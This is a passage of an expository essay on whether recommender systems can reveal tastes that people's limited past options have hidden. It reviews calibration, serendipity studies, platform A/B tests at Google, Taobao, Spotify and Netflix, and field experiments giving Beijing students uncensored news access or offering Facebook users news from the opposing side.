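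Let $p_g$ be the share of genre $g$ in her history and $q_g$ its share of the list. The system picks the list $I$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i \in I} r_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_g p_g \ln\frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes match. Steck adds a little of $p$ to $q$ to avoid dividing by zero. Ruth's history is 70 percent chicken and 30 percent vegetarian, so a list of seven chicken and three vegetarian dinners has a divergence of zero. Replacing one chicken dinner with hake raises it to about 0.11. Calibration therefore penalises the service for offering Ruth fish, and by the same amount for offering it to Dana, who dislikes fish.

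There is a good argument for calibration when the record is a fair guide to what someone wants. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) considers a user who will watch only one film from a list. She is in the mood for romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3, and films in the other genre are worth nothing to her that evening. An extra romance helps only if it is better than all the other romances on the list. If the films' values follow an exponential distribution, the $n$th romance adds value proportional to $0.7/n$, and the $n$th action film adds value proportional to $0.3/n$. The seventh romance and the third action film add the same amount, so the best list of ten has seven romances and three action films.

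But the proportions in this argument are the chances that she *wants* each genre. If Ruth would want fish on two evenings in ten, fish should get two of the ten places by the same reasoning, but calibrating to her history gives it none. Calibration preserves the old mix, so it can't serve someone whose old mix came from having few options. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach similarly note that it can reduce diversity for users with a single past interest.

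Steck recognised that calibration to past viewing doesn't help people escape a narrow range. He suggested blending the target with a distribution that gives every genre some weight:

$$\bar p_g = \beta\, p^0_g + (1-\beta)\, p_g$$

If $p^0$ gives equal weight to chicken, vegetarian and fish dinners, and $\beta$ is 0.3, the target for fish becomes 10 percent. This is a form of exploration, and the designer still has to decide how much each user should get.

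There is little evidence on how people respond to calibration. Of the 53 papers Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed, 88 percent tested it only on existing data, 8 percent ran user studies, and one ran a live experiment. In one of the user studies, Starychfojtu and colleagues asked 32 people to rate recipes suggested for a shopping basket. The participants rated recipes picked purely for similarity significantly worse than recipes picked with diversity or calibration in mind.

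### What users mean by serendipity

For *What Is Serendipity?*, Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) interviewed 17 people in Belgium about discoveries they had made through recommenders. They concluded that people experience serendipity when they come across something unintentionally and find it fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. Each quality can take several forms. A fortuitous item may be unexpected, may be hard to find alone, or may reveal an interest the person didn't know she had. A refreshing one may be new to her, unlike her usual choices, or a return to something she used to enjoy.

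Some of the examples wouldn't count as serendipity under the usual formulas. One man rediscovered Taylor Swift through a TikTok trend, then collected her records and travelled to a concert. A measure that requires novelty would score this as zero. Another man found a new wave band from Belarus that was close to his existing taste, and now goes to a festival in The Hague every year. Binst and colleagues call this taste-deepening serendipity. In their example of taste-broadening serendipity, a man bought moccasin-style shoes that he would never have looked for, and gradually came to like the style.

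The shoe purchase is the closest of these cases to a constrained user trying something new, and it shows how hard such cases are to interpret. The shoes were on sale, so the price as well as the recommendation may have led the buyer to choose them. He also came to like them more after he bought them, which suggests taste formation at least as much as taste discovery.

The interviews are good evidence of what people mean by serendipity, but not of how often recommenders produce it. Many participants struggled to recall a recommendation that had improved their lives. Ten of the 17 were in their twenties, and Binst and colleagues chose people who used these platforms often, so the study provides little evidence about people with few options.

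*RecField* (Oku, 2026) tested recommendations as a background feature. Fifty-seven people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site spent about ten minutes arranging films into collections. For 29 of them, the screen also suggested related films, for example by the same director. On a five-point scale, people with recommendations rated their favourite films higher for making them want to watch (4.02 against 3.61) and for broadening their preferences (3.16 against 2.61). They didn't rate the films as significantly more novel or unexpected, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how serendipitous they found the system as a whole.

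Only 14 percent of the favourites they rated came directly from the recommendation lists. The differences were about as large for the other 86 percent, so the suggestions may have prompted people to search for related films or reconsider ones they knew. Counting only accepted recommendations would miss such effects.

The evidence is weak, though. Each person rated up to five films, but the analysis treated every rating as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The group with recommendations had also seen fewer of their favourites before, which may explain part of their stronger wish to watch them. The "broadened my preferences" responses reflect impressions formed within minutes, and Oku did not check whether anyone later watched the films.

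### Why tests on old records penalise discovery

In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) looked for the point at which more exploration stops helping a user. They generated recommendations with four standard models, using film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and listening records from 1,000 Last.fm users. They measured exploration by the entropy of each recommendation list and usefulness mainly by the hit rate, which is how often the list contains the item the user chose next.

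On Last.fm, one model's hit rate fell steadily as entropy rose, while another's improved at first and then levelled off. On MovieLens, the gains mostly stopped early. Ayiku and colleagues call this saturation, and found that users with short histories reached it sooner. They conclude that systems should adapt the amount of novelty to each user.

However, nobody in the study saw the recommendations. The users had made their choices years earlier, and the researchers checked whether the new lists matched those choices. Suppose Ruth's next recorded dinner was chicken curry. Her original top three included the curry, so that list counts as a hit. Her top three after MMR are roast chicken, lentil soup and hake, so that list counts as a miss, even if she would have loved the hake.

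An option Ruth never had can't appear in her record, so including it in a list can't produce a hit and takes a place from something that might. A falling hit rate may therefore mean that users would dislike the extra variety, or only that they were never able to choose it. Ayiku and colleagues compared lists that happened to have higher or lower entropy instead of deliberately varying exploration, so the lists may also differ in other ways.

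Users with short histories may also appear to saturate early because they have too few records to show an improvement, even if more exploration is helping them. Ayiku and colleagues sorted each user's lists by entropy and counted her as saturated at the first level where her average hit rate didn't rise. Suppose her true hit rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent between two levels. With 100 records at each level, the measured rate would fail to rise only about 3 percent of the time. With one record at each level, it would fail to rise 82 percent of the time, usually because both lists missed. A service that acted on the finding would therefore explore least for users with short histories, about whom it has the least data.

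Many other studies share the problem with hit rates. Xu and Matsumura tested their serendipity system on MovieLens by holding back the last film in each user's record as the test item. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) adds that MovieLens's own recommender shaped which films people rated, so a model that does well on this data may not do well elsewhere.

Better data can reduce the bias. The dataset in *KuaiRec* (2022) records nearly every user's response to nearly every item, so researchers can hide part of it and see how the missing responses distort a test. In *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025), MovieLens users judged recommendations pooled from many algorithms, and those who completed both rounds averaged about 670 films each. These judgments let a film count in a recommender's favour even if the user had never rated it. But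 her judgment of a film she hasn't seen is still a pre-exposure preference.

### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Simulations can track the effects of recommendations over a longer period and across a whole population. Suppose four households each eat the same dish every night, no two households share a dish, and one household's dish is chicken. If a recommender persuades the other three to eat chicken half the time, their own dinners become more varied, but chicken's share of all dinners rises from 25 to 62.5 percent.

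Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, found a similar pattern in simulations that started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. With a fixed probability, a simulated user took an item from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise, the user chose from a pool of 40 percent generally popular items, 40 percent items from the user's own past, and 20 percent random items new to the user. The recommender retrained on the results every month for two simulated years.

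Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and close to 1 when a few items dominate. When users relied more on recommendations, their individual consumption usually became more even, especially on Last.fm, but collective consumption often became more concentrated. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no reliance on recommendations to 0.95 with full reliance. Another recommender increased both individual and collective diversity on Last.fm, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

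Relying more on recommendations gave users a more diverse starting point, but individual diversity still fell month after month at every fixed level of reliance.

An individual's Gini coefficient is a poor measure of new experience because it covers only the items she has already had. If Ruth has eaten five chicken dinners and five lentil dinners, her coefficient is 0. If she then tries hake once, it rises to 0.24, so her first fish dinner counts as a loss of diversity. Part of the decline in diversity over time could come from users trying new things once. Conversely, Barlacchi and colleagues point out that the apparent gain in diversity from one recommender on Last.fm came from users spreading their listening more evenly over music they already knew.

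In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) simulated users with fixed tastes who were unsure about each item's quality and genre. Recommendations based on past consumption made what users consumed more alike by drawing them towards blockbusters, but barely changed how varied each person's consumption was. Because the model keeps tastes fixed, it can't show whether recommendations would change them.

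### Options nobody was shown

Developers can use records of past choices to estimate how a new objective would change people's recommendations and how much it would lower their predicted relevance. They can use propensity weighting to estimate how people would respond to seeing an option more often, but only if the old system sometimes showed it at random.

Designers can use simulations to compare how well different methods would find a hidden taste if it existed. Suppose a designer simulates 1,000 people with Ruth's record and makes half of them fish lovers. If the model scores hake at 0.1 and the service shows three of the five dinners, MMR with $\lambda = 0.5$ finds none of the 500 fish lovers. A service that shows ten dinners and closely follows Steck's blended target would offer fish to all of them.

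This is a useful reason to prefer the blended target, but the designer assumed the figure of 500. The simulation would run just as well with 50 or 900 fish lovers, so it can't show how many real people like Ruth would enjoy fish.

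## Live experiments on recommendation platforms

A platform can find out how many people would take up an option they have never seen by showing it to some of them. The usual method is an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to a new version of the recommender and others to the current version. Because assignment is random, a difference in behaviour that is too large to be chance is an effect of the change. Unlike a test on old records, an A/B test lets people respond to things they never had before. Its results still depend on what the platform measures, usually how much people watch and how often they come back.

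### Rewarding new interests

In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to make a Google platform with billions of users recommend more items outside users' known interests. The recommender chose a few hundred candidates from 10 million items, and a separate ranking model then selected which ones to show.

One change to the recommender's training rewarded variety, with a bonus for spreading its choices more evenly over items. Another rewarded discovery. It multiplied the reward by four whenever a user enjoyed an item from a topic she had not engaged with in the past seven days. A surprising item that she ignored earned no bonus. Chen and colleagues measured each version on old records and then tested it on users:

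| Version | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Topic serendipity | Effect on user enjoyment in the live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recommender | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | (comparison group) |
| Small bonus for variety | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 | No significant gain |
| Larger bonus for variety | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | No significant gain |
| Bonus for discovery | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Significant gain |

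The discovery version was about as diverse as the version with the larger variety bonus and about as accurate as the one with the smaller bonus. Serendipity was the only measure on which it clearly beat both. This supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that variety helps mainly when people like the new items they get. However, when they defined surprise by an item's creator rather than its topic, enjoyment did not change.

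Over the six weeks of the discovery test, treated users engaged with more topics each week than the control group did, and the gap grew. In a further two-week test, Chen and colleagues also gave the recommender data on which past items had been both new and welcome. Enjoyment rose again, people came back on more days, and more of the casual users (active on one to four days in a fortnight) became core users.

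"New" meant only that the person had not engaged with the topic in the past seven days, though. In the training data, 19 percent of interactions qualified for the bonus under this rule, but only 12 percent would have qualified under a one-year rule. So more than a third of the interactions counted as new involved topics that the person had engaged with in the past year.

### Splitting the catalogue as well as the users

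Exploration can also help users indirectly, by finding good videos that nobody has noticed yet. An ordinary A/B test can't measure this benefit, because both groups choose from the same catalogue. If exploration in one group reveals an audience for a new video, the recommender will soon show that video to the other group too. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users of a short-video platform, and each group of users saw only its own group's videos. They kept the shares in proportion, so that 5 percent of users would explore 5 percent of the videos, because 5 percent of users would have been too few to change the whole catalogue much.

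In the exploring group, the platform reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had collected a set number of positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these slots and competed like any other. Su and colleagues then counted the videos that later did well, which they call the discoverable corpus. Exploration found future hits as well as niche videos. Over three months, the exploring group had 48 percent more videos with over 10,000 further positive reactions, 51 percent more with over a million, and 54 percent more with over ten million.

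To test whether a larger catalogue makes people more satisfied, Su and colleagues hid a random share of the videos from some users for four weeks, with 5 percent of traffic in each group. The hidden videos varied between users but stayed the same for each user throughout. The number of satisfied daily users fell, with larger drops when more videos were hidden, and the loss grew over time.

Su and colleagues infer that the extra videos found by exploration will raise satisfaction. This is plausible, but the hidden videos were a random sample that included established favourites, while exploration adds videos that previously had little or no audience. Su and colleagues also note that the benefit may level off once the catalogue is large enough.

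The removal test randomly gave some users fewer options than others, regardless of their tastes. Training a recommender only on the records of users with fewer options could have shown how far limited options mislead a preference learner, but the test measured satisfaction instead.

Another of their tests does show that a system can learn something useful by exploring. Su and colleagues trained one copy of the ranking model on records from users who got exploratory recommendations, and another on records from users who did not. They then used each copy to serve a separate group of users, with no exploratory recommendations in either group. People were more satisfied with the copy trained on exploratory records, and its lead grew over three months, so the gain must have come from better predictions. These predictions drew on many people's responses, and the improvement may have been smaller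 for people with unusual histories.

Su and colleagues also tested their neural linear bandit, which explores by Thompson sampling, for six weeks on 0.3 percent of traffic in each group. Users in the bandit group reacted positively to 1.25 percent more topics than users in the control group, or one extra topic for someone who already likes 80. These new interests may help explain why the method increased the number of satisfied daily users. Showing more fresh videos, which people on this platform like, may also have helped. Positive reactions to videos up to three days old rose by 2.55 percent.

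### Predicting when someone wants something new

People may want something new at some times and not at others. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, built this idea into the last stage of YouTube's recommender, which arranges the page. A model estimates the probability that a user currently wants a video from a channel she has never watched, rather than from a familiar one. The system then fills the page from the top. After placing each video, it recalculates this probability on the assumption that the user is not interested in that video, and uses the result to choose the next one.

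Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that Ruth wants a new channel. If she does, there is a 0.5 probability that she will like the new-channel video at the top of the page. If she doesn't, she won't like it. If she passes over the video, the probability that she wants a new channel falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, by Bayes' rule. A video from a familiar channel then becomes a stronger candidate for second place.

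In a live test of undisclosed length, daily users rose by 0.05 percent. User enjoyment, a measure that combines viewing time, surveys and checks on content quality, rose by 0.09 percent. People watched more new channels and returned to the same new channel more often. When Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the method, stronger diversification always brought more variety and less relevance, but the number of daily users peaked at a medium strength.

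The model learns who wants novelty from whether people watched a new channel when they visited the page. If a user had only seen unappealing new channels, the model would classify her as someone who prefers familiar ones, and the system would show her fewer new channels.

### Interests suggested by language models

A recommender trained on past viewing mostly suggests moves between interests that other viewers have already made. A language model is trained on a much wider range of text, so it may suggest connections missing from the platform's records. In *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried this with Google's Gemini on a short-video platform. They sorted the videos into 761 interests. Given two interests from a user's recent viewing, Gemini named another that would be new to her, and an ordinary recommender chose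 videos within it. Because 761 interests make only 579,121 pairs (761 × 761), they could compute all the answers in advance.

The researchers first trained the model on 7,610 cases of viewers taking up a new interest, ten for each interest. When they had used a random sample instead, a few interests dominated its suggestions. In live tests, whose dates they do not give, the method showed people more unfamiliar interests than the existing recommenders did. Users responded to it better than to the existing exploratory methods, and about as well as to methods that served only known tastes. Watch time also rose, and more people watched videos from many interests within a week.

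However, some suggestions had no logical connection to the user's existing interests. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried to fix this by training the model directly on users' reactions. The model learned to repeat words that earned high rewards, such as "cat" and "toys", and after 5,000 steps only 2 percent of its answers had the right format.

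Using two models worked better than using one. The original model produced five times as many suggestions as before, and a second model, trained on how users had reacted to earlier suggestions, picked the most promising. Users then responded positively to more of the recommended videos and engaged with more interests, though the recommendations were slightly less novel. The increase in interests was larger for active users, perhaps because they had supplied more of the training data. This kind of filter could work against someone with an unusual or restricted history, because it drops suggestions that most people with the same two recent interests disliked.

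Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, replaced the fixed list of interests with a model that takes the titles of videos a person has watched, describes their interests in words, and adds related topics that would be new to them. In a test lasting more than 30 days, the recommender drew candidates from one described interest and one new topic at each request. Watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04 percent, and the number of users with several lasting interests rose by 0.03 percent.

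Videos from the new topics appeared on screen 40.91 percent less often than videos from the described interests, but when one appeared, users were 13.6 percent more likely to watch it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking model is poor at surfacing new content, and that the new topics reveal strong interests that an ordinary recommender misses.

The higher viewing rate is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the videos that users saw had already passed the ranking model. Suppose the model correctly estimates the user's chance of watching each video and shows only videos with at least a 10 percent chance. It shows all 100 candidates from described interests, because each has a 10 percent chance. Of 100 candidates from new topics, 59 have an 11.4 percent chance and 41 have a 2 percent chance, so it shows only the 59.

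Videos from the new topics appeared 41 percent less often, and users were 14 percent more likely to watch the ones that did appear, so the new topics got about a third fewer views in total. The ranking model may have been right that showing the rejected videos would have wasted space, or it may have underrated new topics and let through only the very best videos. The platform would have to show some of the rejected videos at random to find out which is true.

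### Unseen categories on Taobao

*From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that added random items to the candidates for the video feed on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The researchers tested two ways of adding unfamiliar items, and the ranking model still decided which candidates people saw. They counted a category as a discovery if it had not appeared in the user's feed for 15 days.

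One group got random items from such categories. Another got recycled items, which the ranking model had scored highly for that user in the past 30 days but which were not shown because other items took the space on the screen. Each test ran for more than a week on 5 to 10 percent of traffic.

The recycled items raised the number of discovered categories by 3.47 percent and the number of videos that people watched to the end by 2.62 percent, with no significant change in total views. The random items raised the number of discovered categories by only 0.12 percent, which was not significant. The long memory was necessary, because recycling items from only the previous day produced no significant gain.

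Fan and colleagues blame the failure of the random items on a ranking model that overrates unfamiliar things. For items in discovery categories, it predicted about 15 percent more clicks than users made, compared with 4 percent more for other items. Recommenders could still underrate options people have not had, even though this result seems to suggest otherwise. A platform can count clicks only on items it has shown, and it shows the items with the highest predictions, which are the most likely to be overestimates. Its click records therefore contain no evidence of how accurate the model is about unfamiliar items that score too low to be shown.

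The number of discovered categories counts every category that appears in a user's feed, whether or not she watches any of it. The random items barely raised this number, so people probably saw few extra categories. The result therefore also doesn't mean that people dislike random novelty.

The recycled items were discoveries only in a limited sense. If a user ignored camping gear sixteen days ago and has seen none since, she "discovers" it when it appears today. The ranking model had also already predicted that she would like every recycled item. If a model gave fish a low score because of Ruth's old purchases, fish would never enter the pool. The most active users gained 8.91 points on a normalised measure of discovery, while the least active gained nothing because their short records left few items to recycle.

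### First podcasts on Spotify

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the platform. For two weeks in 2019, these users could see a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". For one group, a model chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group got the podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country. The shelf disappeared once a user had streamed or followed any podcast.

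The personalised shelf increased podcast streams per person by 28.9 percent, from 0.077 to 0.099, or about one extra stream for every 45 people. The increase came from more people trying a podcast, not from heavier listening by those who would have tried one anyway.

Among people who listened to at least one podcast, the personalised group's listening was 11.51 percent less varied by category, as measured by entropy. The personalised shelf also changed who listened, so this comparison doesn't prove that it narrowed anyone's listening. But Holtz and colleagues estimate a similar drop for people who would have listened with either shelf. Recommendations based on old tastes can lead people to try something new but keep them within a narrow range of it.

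Holtz and colleagues followed the same users for eleven weeks after the test. The differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. They conclude that a short period of personalised recommendations does not change long-term listening.

The follow-up can't show whether being introduced to podcasts had a lasting effect, because both groups were introduced to them. Spotify also briefly removed the shelf after the test, then brought back the personalised version for everyone in late May, in a less prominent place. The groups may have become more alike partly because the control group was now getting personalised recommendations too.

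### Being shown a film and wanting to watch it

Recommending a film can make people more likely to watch it just by putting it in front of them. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect at Netflix by fitting a statistical model to the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 titles. They estimate that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it.

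Netflix users who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. The average effect of a recommendation explains only 6.8 percent of this gap. Another 51.3 percent arises because the users who get the recommendation were more inclined to watch the title anyway, and 41.9 percent because the recommendation affects them more strongly than it would the average user. What someone watches on Netflix therefore reflects both her own tastes and Netflix's choices about what to show her.

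The model also predicts that random recommendations would reduce viewing by 16 percent, and that showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12 percent. Both figures come from simulations, and Netflix did not try either version on users. The study's live experiment randomly showed people more or less of certain categories. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. That is a good match, but a completely random home page would be a much bigger change than the one in the experiment.

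Guy Aridor, who co-wrote the Netflix study, had earlier worked with other colleagues on a field experiment at the film site MovieLens that separated the effect of exposure from the effect of information. They randomly varied which films the site recommended to each user and which it only showed, and asked users what they expected of films they hadn't watched. Recommending a film increased viewing more than only showing it did, and changes in users' expectations helped explain why. If Ruth buys fish after a recommendation, she may likewise be trusting the service's opinion of what she will like, so her first purchase doesn't show whether that opinion was right.

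### What watch time and return visits measure

Many of the gains in these experiments are tiny. For someone who watches for an hour a day, a 0.04 percent gain in watch time is about a second and a half. This adds up to a lot of viewing across billions of users, but we can infer little from it about any one of them. A small average gain can also come from large effects on a few people. Watch time would rise by 0.04 percent if one typical user in 2,500 doubled her viewing after finding a new interest and nobody else changed. A platform looking for constrained users would need to know how the effect varies from person to person.

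Longer viewing is weak evidence of preference, because people may watch longer when they enjoy something or when they find it hard to stop. Return visits are somewhat better evidence, since each one involves a new decision on another day, but habit brings people back too. Chen and colleagues treat casual users becoming core users as a sign of a better long-term experience. This change is good for the platform, but a casual user may be content to visit twice a week. These measures also leave out what people would otherwise have done with the time.

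Su and colleagues count daily users only if a model trained on satisfaction surveys predicts that they were satisfied, which is better than counting minutes. Zielnicki and colleagues use viewing to estimate the value of recommendations to Netflix, and avoid precise claims about their value to users. A platform could learn more by asking people some weeks later whether they were glad they found a new interest. Their answers would be closer to what most philosophical accounts of preference require, although the platform might have influenced them too.

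### Constrained users and lasting change

None of these experiments identified people whose past options were limited by money, place, rules or custom. Several compared light and heavy users instead, with mixed results. Most of the gain in satisfied watch time from the 2026 personas came from casual users, while recycling on Taobao and the 2025 filter did more for active ones. But heavy use is a poor guide to who is constrained, because light users may have plenty of other things to do and heavy users may watch so much because they have few alternatives. The persona system also excluded anyone with too little viewing history. Spotify's podcast newcomers could all afford a subscription, and some may have listened to podcasts elsewhere.

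Spotify's was the only company experiment that followed people after the change in recommendations had ended. The others measured new interests while the new recommendations were still running, so a growing number of topics could mean that people were discovering tastes they already had, forming new ones, or simply responding to a continuing supply of suggestions.

Yu Liang and Martijn Willemsen (2022) studied whether using a tool to explore a music genre changed what people listened to outside the tool. Participants used it in four sessions over six weeks, and the researchers varied how closely the first playlist matched each person's existing taste. The closeness of this match affected how far people explored in the second session, but the effect then faded. Over the six weeks, the tracks that participants played most on Spotify moved slightly towards the genre they were exploring, which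 suggests some change in taste beyond the tool. But participants had picked the genre themselves, and the six weeks covered only the period when they were using the tool.

A longer follow-up would not be enough on a platform that keeps learning. Suppose the grocery delivery service explores for a month, Ruth buys fish twice, and the service then returns to its usual method. Her record now includes fish, so the usual method may keep recommending it. If she still buys fish a year later, she may have a lasting taste for it or may be accepting whatever the service puts at the top of the page.

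The service could separate these explanations by deleting that month's purchases from the profiles of a randomly chosen half of its users. If people in that half looked for fish on their own, this would be much better evidence of a lasting preference. Holtz and colleagues measured listening that began outside the home page, such as through a search. The personalised shelf increased this listening by 10.47 percent during the test, but the increase also faded quickly.

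## Field experiments that widen access to news and information

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing a way around the Great Firewall, the system China's government uses to block foreign websites. This removed an outside limit on what the students could read, whereas the platform experiments suggested new items from catalogues people could already use. Chen and Yang found that free access alone led hardly any students to read blocked news, but that temporary encouragement produced a lasting increase.

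### Access with and without encouragement

Chen and Yang (2018) describe the experiment in detail in a draft with almost the same results. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities, without mentioning the internet or censorship. Of these, 331 already used tools to get around the firewall, so the researchers followed them only for comparison. They randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups:

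| Group | Students | Free tool for 18 months | Encouragement for 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The tool was a fast commercial service worth $25 a month, and it took less than a minute to set up. It recorded which foreign sites students visited, as stated in the user agreement.

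To encourage students to use their access, the researchers spent two months sending newsletters about blocked websites, including the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and pointed out that Chinese outlets often report sensitive events differently. Over the next two months, they sent four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find each answer within a couple of minutes on the front page of the *Times*'s Chinese edition. In the terms used earlier, one group got access alone and another got a supported trial.

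### Eighteen months of apparent indifference

Only 55 percent of the access-only students activated the tool, despite repeated reminders. When the researchers gave 100 students a free account with a Chinese video service, 86 percent activated it within a week, so the low rate wasn't just a matter of students ignoring free offers.

Students who used the tool regularly spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. But fewer than 5 percent of them regularly visited foreign news sites, and the others showed no sign of gradually starting to.

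An observer who saw only this group would probably conclude that the students had no interest in foreign news. If a student never opened the *Times* in eighteen months (about 78 weeks), the formula used for Dana, who walks past a fishmonger every day and never buys fish, gives an estimated 1 in 80 chance that the student will read it in any given week. The estimate seems well founded, because the student had a free, working connection and plenty of time to look around.

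The students in the combined group show why this conclusion is wrong. Random assignment gave them much the same initial interests as the access-only students, so the observer would have made the same prediction about them. Their reading did not increase while they were getting the newsletters, but it rose once the quizzes began, to an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *Times* among students who had activated the tool. The quizzes ended in March 2016, but the students kept reading until the free access ended in April 2017.

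| After the encouragement had ended | Access only | Access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Still using the tool regularly | 40% | 46% |
| Minutes a week on the *New York Times* | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Minutes a week on Wikipedia | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Minutes a day on all foreign sites | 31 | 32 |

The averages count students who never activated the tool as zero. An extra 3.4 minutes a week is not much, though paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week on the *Times* website. Among students who had activated the tool, the gap between the medians was even wider, so the increase didn't come from a few heavy readers. Encouraged students also read more in weeks when Chinese outlets left out more news. When the Panama Papers revealed the offshore holdings of politicians around the world, their reading time was 157 percent above its average. The share of encouraged students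 who visited the site regularly varied much less, which suggests that they visited fairly steadily and stayed longer when there was more they hadn't read elsewhere.

So the access-only students' behaviour was good evidence of what they would do if nothing else changed, but not of a lasting lack of interest. A better record of exposure would not have prevented the mistake of inferring one. After the newsletters went out, the encouraged students knew about the *Times* and could open it for free, but still didn't. A model that separates dislike from lack of exposure would have classified this as dislike, when the students actually lacked experience of reading it.

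The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) quotes Yang as saying, "We need to tell people where to look." His experiment suggests that this guidance isn't enough on its own, because the newsletters already provided it. But the quizzes might not have worked without the newsletters, since every encouraged student got the newsletters first.

The quizzes were also cheap, since a student could earn at most $10 from them, while 18 months of access cost $450 at the list price. But without the access, the quizzes could not have led students to read anything.

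### Paying for access

The extra reading continued after the quizzes ended, but the students still had the tool for free. When the subscription ran out, Chen and Yang offered to renew it for $4.50 a month, which was a stricter test of persistence. About 23 percent of the students in the combined group paid, a significantly higher share than in the access-only group. Fewer than 1 percent of the control group bought the tool.

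Including those who said they would buy another tool, 52 percent of students in the combined group expected to keep their access, compared with nearly 21 percent in the access-only group. These figures include intentions that nobody checked. In a test designed to reward honest answers, students in the combined group were also willing to pay about a third more for such a tool than before.

Students may have renewed for reasons other than foreign news. The access-only students read almost none, so those who wanted to keep the tool presumably wanted it for Google, social media or entertainment. Some of the encouraged students will have renewed for the same reasons. Chen and Yang's browsing records end with the free access, so they don't show how much news students read once they were paying for the tool.

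### What the students came to believe

Students who got both the tool and the encouragement came to think they could learn more from foreign outlets, and trusted them more and Chinese outlets less. They also correctly answered about 0.9 more of seven questions on recent censored events, and their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. Students who got the encouragement without the tool hardly differed from the control group, so the newsletters and quizzes alone did not produce these changes.

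More information didn't always bring the students closer to the truth. Chen and Yang paid them for accurate forecasts of where the Shanghai stock index would end 2017. The encouraged students' average forecast was about 3,046, roughly 317 points below that of students who had not read foreign news. The index closed at 3,307, closer to the second group's forecast. This makes it harder to treat preferences after exposure as informed preferences, since reading one good newspaper for a year can correct some errors and introduce others.

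Chen and Yang explain the lasting increase with a bandit model. A student who thinks foreign news is worth little never tries it, and so never learns otherwise. The quizzes gave students a reason to try it, and they corrected their estimates after doing so. The changes in students' opinions of foreign outlets fit this account.

They acknowledge other possible explanations. Students may have formed a habit, come to overrate foreign news, or needed a push to get past a one-time mental barrier. A quiz from a university research team may also have made the site seem safer to visit. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it revealed an existing taste or created a new one, though habit alone would not necessarily have changed students' beliefs about the outlets.

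### News from the other political side

Most Americans rarely read news from the political side they oppose, even though they can whenever they like. In early 2018 the economist Ro'ee Levy surveyed 37,494 Facebook users and offered randomly chosen groups four liberal or four conservative outlets to follow. Levy (2021) found in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* that the offers changed which news sites people visited.

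In slides on the experiment, Levy (2024) reports that 48 percent of people offered outlets from the opposing side subscribed to at least one, compared with 59 percent of those offered outlets from their own side. Many people who didn't follow opposing news were willing to do so when somebody made it easy. *Does diverse news decrease polarization* quotes figures from the study showing that the offer raised visits to the opposing outlets' websites from 1.70 to about 3.04 per person over the next two weeks. People still visited sites on their own side far more often, about 13 times in two weeks in the control group.

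About two months after the offer, Levy asked people to rate how warmly they felt towards each party on a 100-degree scale. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other party was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered outlets they were likely to agree with. He found no evidence that the outlets' slant changed opinions on political issues.

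The extra visits are weaker evidence of a lasting preference than the reading in Beijing. A Facebook subscription keeps adding posts to a person's feed until she cancels it, so the exposure was still going on when Levy counted the visits.

Levy also shows why the number of posts a person sees is a poor guide to what she wants. He writes the exposure of person $i$ to outlet $j$ as

$$E_{ij} = S_{ij}\,P_{ij}\,U_i$$

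where $S_{ij}$ is 1 if she subscribes to the outlet and 0 if she doesn't, $P_{ij}$ is the share of her feed that Facebook gives to a subscribed outlet, and $U_i$ is the number of posts she sees. Suppose she subscribes to one outlet on each side and sees 1,000 posts. If Facebook gives 3 percent of her feed to the outlet she agrees with and 1 percent to the other, she sees 30 posts from one and 10 from the other, although she chose both. Levy found a difference in this direction. Facebook may have been responding to what people had clicked on before, in which case their old habits were limiting the trial they had just agreed to.

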